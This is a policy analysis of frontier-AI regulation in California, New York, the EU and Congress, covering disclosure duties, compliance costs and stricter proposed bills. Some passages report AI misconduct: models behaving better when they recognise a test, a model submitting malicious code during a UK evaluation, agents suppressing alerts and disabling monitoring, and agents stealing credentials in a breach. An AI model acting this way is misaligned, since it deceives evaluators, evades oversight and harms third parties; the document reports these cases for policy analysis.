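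The July draft of SB 53 would have required developers to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. For each outside evaluator, developers would also have had to disclose how much access it had before release, whether it was independent, and what limits the company had placed on what the evaluator could say. Under the final act, a large developer need only summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so a reader can't easily tell whether an evaluator had a month of unrestricted testing or an afternoon using a chat interface.

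Another California law, AB 2013, has required AI companies to disclose more about their training data since January 2026. Bommasani hoped it would add to transparency, according to CalMatters (2025). If the disclosures are detailed enough, they might help researchers judge whether a model was trained on a test's questions, but they won't help researchers check claims about safeguards or monitoring.

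### What redactions hide

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A precise account of how a monitor works could help an attacker or a model get past it. The business groups that wrote to California's legislators warned that the state's files could become a target, and quoted the working group's advice to disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully. The same advice allowed for publishing general details about a model's risks, so it supports selective redaction more than secrecy.

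The groups also said it would be better not to require sensitive information at all than to make companies justify each redaction. Dropping the requirement would remove a useful clue, because when a company must state what kind of material it removed and why, readers at least know that something is missing and can ask about it.

However, a reader without the full text cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary. If a company blacks out a failed test and cites cybersecurity, the explanation will look much like an honest one. An auditor in Illinois will have the full text, but California's Attorney General would probably have to subpoena it. Companies must keep unredacted copies for five years, so the evidence should still exist when an investigator asks for it. CalMatters reported that even the incident reports legislators receive may omit what companies call trade secrets.

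### When a model recognises the test

A published test result can be accurate and still give the wrong impression, if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Let b be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it thinks the situation is real, and p the share of test cases that it recognises as tests. If it always behaves well in those cases, the evaluator will measure a rate of

(1 − p)b.

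A model that misbehaves 10 percent of the time, but recognises 80 percent of the tests and behaves well in those, will misbehave in only 2 percent of the tests. The developer could publish that figure in good faith, and an auditor who repeated the tests would get about the same result.

The problem already affects how experts read results. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The newer models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone cannot show whether they are safer or better at spotting an artificial situation.

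Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, or look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, though a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. They can also study records of what models did during ordinary work inside the company, when there was no test to recognise, but only the developer can provide those records. Evaluators with deep access can also find weaknesses in a company's safeguards that its published policies would not reveal. In October 2026, for example, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

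### The White House Accord

The federal government has asked developers to accept outside audits voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will apply them.

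An internal safety team can see almost everything, but its members work for the managers whose decisions they examine. An outside auditor is more independent. If a company cooperates, a voluntary audit can establish much of what the Illinois audit is meant to, including whether the company's controls exist and staff use them. It may also happen sooner, since the Illinois audits are more than a year away.

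A company that volunteers for an audit can usually decide what the auditor examines and whether to publish the findings, and it can replace an auditor it dislikes. A favourable report would therefore be weak evidence about anything outside the agreed scope, and there could be many reasons why no report was published. A voluntary audit also can't show how the company compares with one that declined to take part.

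Such an audit could still create legal obligations. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor has approved its safeguards, SB 53 and California's Unfair Competition Law require that statement to be true, and a prosecutor could subpoena the auditor's full report to check it. The accord may also weaken the argument for waiting until 2030, because six large companies have now agreed to find auditors by the end of 2026. If they succeed, a shortage of auditors will be a weak reason to wait, although the first audits may not be good.

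## Do disclosure duties favour the largest developers?

Writing a safety framework costs a company that earns $500 million a year about as much as it costs one that earns $50 billion, so a duty to publish one could help the largest developers outlast smaller rivals. Supporters of SB 53 answer that disclosure does little to entrench large developers. A developer needs no permission before it releases a model, the documents cost little compared with training, and the revenue threshold exempts small firms from most of the work.

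Anthropic has argued more often than anyone else that disclosure duties can spare smaller companies. In a letter printed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it praised SB 53 for exempting them from "unnecessary regulatory burdens" and said the bill would formalise what it and many rivals already did. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the bill struck a good balance, partly because it distinguished large companies from small ones. Amodei said the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" doing so.

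The sponsors of New York's law, Gounardes and Bores, pointed out in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025) that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily signed the European Union's code of practice, which suggested that businesses could tolerate such rules. Bores added in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that without minimum standards, a company that skips safety steps can reach the market first and put pressure on others to do the same. If he is right, regulation mainly benefits careful companies, whatever their size.

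### What compliance costs

There seems to be no official estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated the state's own costs under the July 2025 draft, but not the companies'. Two outside estimates, from opposite sides of the debate, give some idea of the scale, though both concern stricter rules than California's.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the most demanding text then under negotiation for the European AI Act. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted binding rules and so had an interest in a low figure, but it cautiously assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, and would fail its first outside evaluation and pay for a second. For a model at the 10^26 threshold, it estimated about €640,000 for internal testing,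 €410,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total of €1.4 million was 0.07 percent of the roughly €2 billion it expected a company to invest in building such a model.

That percentage is probably too low, because the €2 billion includes chips the company could reuse for later models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training at the threshold at around $100 million, which would raise the share to about 1.5 percent. Fixed costs also take up a larger share of spending on smaller projects. In The Future Society's figures, compliance took 1.34 percent of the investment for a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power, about 19 times the share for the larger model.

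In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025), a critic of the RAISE Act, used several leading language models to estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply with the June 2025 draft. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At a hypothetical rate of $250 an hour, the first year would cost between about $270,000 and $700,000.

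Rinehart warned that official projections for AI bills may be too optimistic, and language models' estimates of hours are weak evidence of how much time lawyers and engineers will spend. But that draft required outside audits and banned "unreasonably" risky releases, and New York dropped both provisions. Even a critic's method produced a figure no higher than the supporters' did.

Either figure is small compared with the cost of the model. The need for computing power keeps far more companies out of frontier development than paperwork does. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), training programmes for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and projections for late 2027 are $1 billion to $3 billion per model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concludes more generally that a developer able to train at this scale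 can also afford to comply.

### A fixed cost meets a threshold

At The Future Society's price per model, a company that released four models a year would spend about €5.7 million. SB 53 doesn't require the outside evaluations included in that price, so $5 million is a generous estimate of the yearly cost of complying with it. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion.

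The table shows how the threshold affects that pattern. Its figure for what a frontier developer below the threshold spends on its lighter duties, $100,000 a year, is also invented.

| Annual revenue | Cost if every frontier developer had the full duties | Cost with the $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0.2% |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0.025% |
| $510 million | 0.98% | 0.98% |
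| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The revenue threshold exempts the smaller developers that would find the cost hardest to bear, but a company that crosses it takes on the full cost at once. A company that keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit would need about $25 million in extra sales to pay for the new duties, so on paper it would be better off with revenue of $499 million than $510 million.

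Few AI companies are likely to hold back sales for this reason, because their revenue grows past this range so quickly. A company that doubles its revenue every year goes from $500 million to $525 million in less than four weeks. Amodei (2025) reported in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, and at that pace the same step takes about a week. The act's threshold also applies to revenue in the previous calendar year, so the heavier duties start only in the January after a company passes it.

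The company most exposed is therefore one that has just passed $500 million, grows slowly and loses money. It would have to take the $5 million from funds raised for research, enough to pay ten researchers $500,000 each. That is a real cost, but slow growth and losses would be more serious problems for such a company.

Revenue is also a poor guide to which companies are new to the field. A carmaker that trained its first frontier model would count as large from the start. Bommasani and colleagues warned of this in a passage that business groups quoted to the Assembly committee, though the act's computing threshold excludes companies that merely use AI. A well-funded start-up, by contrast, could train a frontier model and owe only the lighter duties if its revenue was low. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product.

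### How the costs could grow

Every new state law adds some cost. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), described New York's act as another unique state standard, even though its framework requirements use California's language. For example, a privately held large developer must tell New York who owns 5 percent or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. Suppose each additional state costs $200,000 a year in filings and legal advice. With twenty states, the $5 million would become $8.8 million, or 1.8 percent of revenue at the threshold and 0.02 percent at $50 billion. The cost would rise much faster if the states also began to demand different frameworks, which New York's power to write rules makes possible.

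New York's fee is a smaller worry. Only large developers pay it, and MultiState reports no amount. If the office's work cost $5 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. If they paid in proportion to revenue and the other four earned $50 billion each, that company would pay about $12,000. Whether the fee favours the largest developers therefore depends mainly on how New York divides it.

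Frontier developers below the revenue line still have to publish basic facts about each model and report critical incidents. Publishing these facts is trivial for a company that has just spent $100 million on training. Reporting incidents may be harder, since meeting New York's 72-hour deadline requires someone to monitor the systems at weekends, but a company that trains frontier models should have someone doing that anyway.

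Most AI start-ups build on another company's frontier model instead of training their own. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that duties on these start-ups could concentrate the market, because high compliance costs might keep some of them out or force them to leave. SB 53 largely avoids this problem, because a start-up that lightly adapts another company's model does not itself use enough computing power to count as a frontier developer.

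Some of the cost may still reach exempt companies through their customers and investors. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* predicts that transparency reports and risk assessments will become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, so start-ups may find it worthwhile to adopt them voluntarily. A start-up that lost a contract because it had no framework would feel pressure to adopt one. It could at least copy from the large developers' frameworks, which are free to read.

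Publication helps entrants in that way, which is also why the business groups that wrote to California's legislators worried about trade secrets. But only the large companies have the full publishing duties, so leaked know-how would mostly flow from leaders to followers. That would not entrench the leaders, though it might weaken the incentive to invent new safeguards.

Legislators could also lower the thresholds later. In 2025, however, they raised the revenue threshold and dropped a provision from an earlier draft that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation. If nobody amends the revenue threshold, inflation will still slowly lower it in real terms. At 3 percent a year, $500 million in 2036 will be worth about $370 million in today's money.

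Pressure to lower the computing threshold will probably come sooner. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need a tenth as many after a little over two years, and its developer would have no disclosure duties. A state that wanted to keep covering such models would have to lower the threshold, which would bring in many more companies.

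### Foreign and open-weight rivals

Disclosure duties could put the large American companies at a disadvantage instead of entrenching them if some other developers escape the duties altogether. The business groups gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. Bommasani and colleagues used the same example to warn that thresholds based on a developer's size may miss important companies.

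SB 53's computing threshold would have excluded DeepSeek's best-known early model, V3, even if the company had earned billions in California. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active at a time. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

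A foreign developer that did pass both thresholds would be hard to pursue if it had no office or assets in the state, and an open-weight model can spread there without either. This enforcement gap is more serious for safety than for competition. It puts American companies at only a slight disadvantage, since complying with the duty costs a leading developer about 0.01 percent of its revenue.

### The accusations of regulatory capture

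The best-known charge that SB 53 serves a large company came from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (reported in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company or industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.

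Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers.

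Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn accepts that big companies comply more easily, but notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite extensive regulation. This comparison understates the risk, because losing one of a handful of potential frontier developers would matter much more than preventing one restaurant from opening.

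Sacks's accusation still fits SB 53 poorly. Anthropic's revenue was about 14 times the threshold when Amodei replied, so the exemption it had proposed helped its smaller rivals, not Anthropic. A more plausible version of the charge is that the bill burdens Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic was already doing most of what the bill required, so complying would cost it little, while a big rival that published less would have to catch up. That could be a commercial reason to support the bill, and Anthropic came close to giving it in its letter, where it said that without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. But spending a few million dollars to catch up would not weaken Google or SpaceX-owned xAI.

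OpenAI met similar suspicion in August 2026, when it asked California to add monitoring and security requirements to a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports one expert's view that OpenAI might partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but that the change could also protect its lead by hindering competitors. It might also reassure regulators and investors after the Hugging Face breach.

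Here the worry about competitors has more substance, whatever OpenAI's motive was. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of computing power, and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". These costs behave differently as a company grows. Let F be the part of a duty's annual cost that is the same for every company, v the part that rises with revenue, as a share of revenue, and R a company's revenue. The duty then takes a share of revenue equal to

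F/R + v.

Only the fixed part of the cost gives large companies an advantage over small ones, because the part that grows in proportion to revenue takes the same share from both. Suppose that building a monitoring system costs $50 million a year in engineering, and that the computing power to run it costs 2 percent of revenue. The total would be 12 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 2.1 percent for one with $50 billion. The whole gap comes from the engineering, so it would shrink if smaller developers could buy a monitoring system from a supplier instead of building their own.

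On this view, the argument over motives matters less. SB 53 would be no harder for a start-up to comply with if Anthropic had backed it for selfish reasons, and OpenAI's proposals could burden smaller rivals even if OpenAI made them sincerely.

### Why permission would cost entrants more

Sacks complained that a "DMV for AI" would make models wait in long queues for testing and approval. SB 53 creates no queue, because a developer can publish its transparency report on the day of release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes the kind of system Sacks had in mind, in which only developers that submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier models.

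Waiting for a test or licence is much more expensive than writing disclosure documents. Suppose a start-up has $300 million in funding and spends $20 million a month. Documents that cost $5 million would use less than 2 percent of its funding. A month's wait for an outside test would cost another $20 million, and a six-month wait for a licence would cost $120 million, or 40 percent of its funding. A large developer might lose more in total from the same wait, but it could keep selling its existing models in the meantime.

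*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) separates two arguments against safety rules, compliance costs and delays to market, and disputes that companies must give up protection to stay fast. The cost argument is weak against disclosure duties, and the delay argument hardly applies to them. A licensing agency could limit delays by promising a decision within, say, 30 days, though a short deadline would also limit how much it could examine.

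SB 1047 went well beyond disclosure but did not require a licence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. By that reasoning, a state could require considerably more than disclosure without shutting out many entrants.

### Is disclosure easy on entrants only because it is easy on everyone?

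SB 53 costs large developers little because it requires little of them. A company that may choose its own thresholds and safeguards will rarely choose ones it cannot afford. If small firms' costs were low for the same reason, a stricter law would also make it harder to enter the market, and legislators would have to choose between stricter rules and easier entry.

The late changes to SB 53 suggest that legislators could help smaller and larger developers at the same time. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. Legislators raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, which exempted companies that earn between $100 million and $500 million. They also dropped the audits and cut the maximum fine, which helped only the large developers that the law still covered.

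California could therefore have kept the audits and the higher fines without raising costs for any company below the $500 million revenue threshold. A $2 million annual audit would have cost a company at the threshold 0.4 percent of its revenue, and a company with $50 billion in revenue 0.004 percent. Investors might worry about what a start-up will owe once it grows, but few would refuse to fund one because it may have to pay for an audit after it reaches the threshold.

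Stricter rules entrench the largest developers only when they impose costs that small companies can't avoid, such as a licence that every developer needs, or when they burden companies just above the size threshold. In the rest of the market, legislators gave up enforcement and gained little extra competition.

### Binding large developers harder

Several changes would increase the burden on large developers while adding hardly any for entrants. The simplest is to scale fines with revenue. If SB 53's maximum fine rose in proportion to revenue above the threshold, it would be $100 million for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Legislators have drafted scaled fines before. SB 1047 and the June 2025 draft of the RAISE Act both tied fines to the cost of computing. Rinehart says the RAISE draft set them at 5 percent of that cost for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. Heavier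 fines can lead developers to weaken the promises they write for themselves, so these fines would work best alongside a legal minimum for those promises.

Duties could also rise in steps. If a state required audits only above $5 billion in revenue, the $2 million audit would cost the smallest audited company 0.04 percent of revenue. Alternatively, the state could give companies a few years to prepare after they cross the threshold. American securities law has done this since 2012, when Congress let newly listed companies delay an outside audit of their financial controls for up to five years, unless they grow very large first.

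States could lower entrants' other costs too. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly to support "equitable innovation". The Appropriations Committee reported an estimate of $2.5 million for the planning, which goes ahead only if the Legislature funds it. Since one training run at the threshold costs about $100 million, CalCompute is more likely to help universities study models than to help a start-up build a frontier one. A public set of safety tests would be cheaper than a cluster, and it would spare each small developer the fixed cost of designing its own.

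All of these designs leave a gap, because a small company can also produce a dangerous model. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that SB 53 should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. That would close the gap, but it would also extend the full duties to the companies least able to pay for them. A narrower option is to add duties for a small developer only when its model shows a specific dangerous ability, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Most entrants would then pay nothing extra, though someone would first have to test their models for such abilities.

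## What would stricter rules add, and could they survive challenge?

SB 53's main weaknesses are that it sets no minimum standard, defines incidents narrowly, imposes small fines and requires no outside checks. The European Union already has stronger rules on most of these points, and legislators in Sacramento and Washington have proposed others. A new American rule would have to survive in court, where opponents could argue that federal law overrides it or that it forces companies to speak against their will.

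### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in Europe, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce those risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. These duties set a legal minimum, but a vague one, because the act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

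Most leading developers meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only this chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the act and show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, how it does so.

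Under the chapter, a company writes a safety framework, as in California. For each model, it then looks for systemic risks, which must include cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It tests the model and compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance. These tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It sets out its results and reasons in a model report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time it releases the model.

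The code still lets each company choose its own tiers and decide what risk is acceptable. But the AI Office receives the unredacted framework, whereas California's officials see what the public sees. The code also calls for outside evaluators in most cases and covers more incidents. For example, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

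The bigger difference is that the AI Office can object to a weak framework even if the developer follows it, because the act requires the company to reduce the risk whatever its framework contains. California's Attorney General has to find a promise that the developer broke. The framework that xAI published in June 2026 refers to risk tiers but lists none. That may be lawful in California, but European officials can ask for the tiers and judge whether they are measurable.

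### Europe's powers and what it has done with them

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the AI Office's powers in the order it might use them. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order the company to correct a problem, and impose a fine. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

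For the company in the earlier example, with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million. If it faced a 10 percent chance of the full fine, the expected cost would be $60 million, more than the roughly $38 million it would lose by delaying a release for two weeks. Under SB 53, the same company's expected fine was $100,000. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and if the fine were a tenth of that, the expected cost would be $6 million, again less than the cost of the delay.

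In the earlier model of a developer's incentives, a $600 million fine for breaking a self-written rule would lead the developer to promise nothing. That response is less useful under European law, because the act would still require a company with an empty framework to reduce its models' risks, and the Office could fine it for failing to.

So far the AI Office has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026)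 describes it as new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. By then the Commission had apparently not imposed any fines or recalled any models.

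Uuk also reports that an open letter from three European AI policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the Commission to go further. The signatories complained that the strictest duties still rest on companies' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). California's emergency office has two people for SB 53, but the EU unit has to cover every general-purpose model that poses systemic risk in the European market.

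Europe's wider reporting duties did not give it early warning of the Hugging Face breach either. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post. The act's duties apply mainly to models that a company offers in Europe, and the research model behind most of the attack had not been released.

European enforcement could still strengthen SB 53 indirectly. If the AI Office persuaded OpenAI to tighten the framework it publishes for both sets of rules, California's Attorney General could enforce the stricter promise. But OpenAI keeps a fuller version for Europe, so it could add the stricter terms to that version and leave the published summary unchanged.

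### What OpenAI asked California to change

OpenAI's request of 21 August 2026 focused on incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around internal controls.

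SB 53's incident list already covers large unreleased models, so the more important change is that an incident would no longer have to injure anyone. The new definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents took credentials and private data.

The definition fits some other events badly. The agents that suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring inside OpenAI did not need to attack a third party to do so. An agent that hijacked and defaced a website would fall outside the definition if the site held nothing confidential. The word "could" might cover failed attacks, which would make the rule a limited form of near-miss reporting, though a company could read the word more narrowly.

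The duty to monitor would change SB 53 more than the new definition would. The law now requires a developer to monitor its own use of models only as far as it has promised to in its framework. OpenAI, which had particular reason to know why a minimum standard was needed, proposes a narrow one. A developer that did not monitor its experiments would break the law whatever its framework contained.

None of the changes Constantin describes would raise the fines or let an outsider inspect the monitoring. A developer would still decide for itself whether an alert counted as an incident.

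### Evaluators inside the companies

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which goes well beyond OpenAI's request. At the August hearing, she had questioned whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The bill would add "substantive requirements, embedded evaluators, and regulatory enforcement powers" to SB 53's disclosure duties, according to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

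AB 1 would extend incident reporting to the kinds of loss of control that occurred in the summer of 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. The current act leaves the timing and depth of these assessments largely to each company's framework.

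The state would also assign evaluators to work inside the large developers. This would address the lack of verification more thoroughly than the Illinois audit, because the company would not choose its evaluator and the evaluator would be there when something went wrong. In August the legislature had passed a much milder bill by Senator Jerry McNerney and sent it to Newsom. That bill would set up independent bodies to check safety claims under a voluntary scheme, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*.

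AB 1 would also change the definition of a large frontier developer from a company that earns $500 million to one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A well-funded laboratory with no sales, which has only light duties today, would then have the full duties.

Under the bill, the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical incident or to make a company disclose information about one. Such an order could have stopped OpenAI's tests in July 2026 if the office had known about them. Faster reports and resident evaluators would make the office more likely to know about such tests. Two employees could hardly supervise all this, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on its budget.

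### Speed limits

Attorney General Rob Bonta is one of the sponsors of a separate bill from state senator Josh Becker, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls its limits "speed limits".

The bill would first require large developers to publish a monthly report on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that companies would then face a cap on the share of computing power they devote to self-improvement, and would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services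 would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name.

The state could also require that a minimum share of computing power be used to reduce risk. Before imposing any of these measures, it would have to make findings and consider less burdensome alternatives, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

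A cap on the share of chips used for self-improvement limits growth less than it appears to. Suppose a laboratory has 500,000 chips and uses 20 percent of them, or 100,000, for self-improvement. A 10 percent cap would cut that to 50,000, but if the laboratory then doubled its stock to a million chips, it could use 100,000 again. The state would have to lower the percentage as companies grew, which may be one reason for the quarterly reviews.

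The categories would also be hard to police. Training a model to detect software flaws might reduce risk or make the model better at attacking software, and a company near its cap would prefer to call the work risk reduction. Evaluators could count chips fairly reliably, but they would need to understand the research to tell what the chips were used for.

Other proposals made the same day were even stricter. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards, and plans for shutting down unsafe systems in an emergency.

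### What New York can do without a new law

New York's financial regulator may be able to make disclosure more useful without new legislation. The RAISE Act requires developers to describe certain topics "in detail", and the regulator's new office could use its rulemaking power to specify what that means. For instance, a rule might require a developer to give the score that triggers a safeguard, or to identify the person who can block a release.

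The department has made vague plans more specific before. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation told banks and insurers to write security programmes based largely on their own risk assessments. In 2023 it amended the regulation to require independent audits at the largest companies, multi-factor authentication for almost anyone who uses a company's systems, and an annual compliance filing signed by the chief executive. It could do this because it had six years of filings and incident reports to learn from and the power to examine the companies it licenses.

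The office has less authority over AI developers. The RAISE Act is about frameworks, reports and incidents, so a rule that set a maximum level of risk would invite a lawsuit on the grounds that the office had exceeded its powers. The office also can't change the incident definition or the fines, which are in the statute. Only the legislature could restore the fines in earlier versions of the act, which started at $10 million and rose to $30 million for later violations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

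### When disclosure becomes permission

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department for frontier AI. All three provide for evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by then.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would mostly add verification and a power to intervene, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start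 for 18 months.

Disclosure rules differ from permission rules in what happens if officials do nothing. Under SB 53, the EU's rules, AB 1 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer can still release its model, although officials could intervene under the last three. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer can't release its model until an official approves it. Becker's waiting period falls between the two, because the developer must wait but can then release the model without an answer.

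| Measure | Main repair to disclosure | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Officials can judge the framework; fines of up to 3 percent of turnover | Release goes ahead |
| OpenAI's proposals for SB 53 | Broader incidents; a duty to monitor | Release goes ahead |
| AB 1 (California) | Broader and faster incident reports; state-assigned evaluators | Release goes ahead |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | Verified monthly figures on computing power | Work goes ahead after a wait and within any cap |
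| New York rules under the RAISE Act | More specific frameworks and filings | Release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Evaluations and a power to block | Release goes ahead |
| SAFE AI Act (federal draft) | Evaluators inside companies; liability | Release goes ahead unless officials block it |
| MONITOR Act (federal) | Official approval | Release waits |

The default matters because small offices often do nothing. Dangerous models may be released unexamined if an understaffed agency has to step in to block them, while harmless models may be delayed if companies must wait for its approval. Supporters of approval can argue that releasing a dangerous model could kill people, while delaying a harmless one costs money. That argument is strong for the most dangerous models but weaker for most others, so any approval rule needs a threshold that identifies the dangerous ones reasonably well.

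A ban is stricter than either. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to prohibit self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. The ban would remain if officials never wrote the safeguards.

### Could Washington override the state laws?

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". He directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones. The laws the order singled out included those that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the administration could also use federal funding as leverage against states.

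An executive order cannot override a state law, but Congress can, and so can a federal agency if Congress has given it the authority. The order therefore works mainly by directing other parts of the government to look for grounds to sue or regulate.

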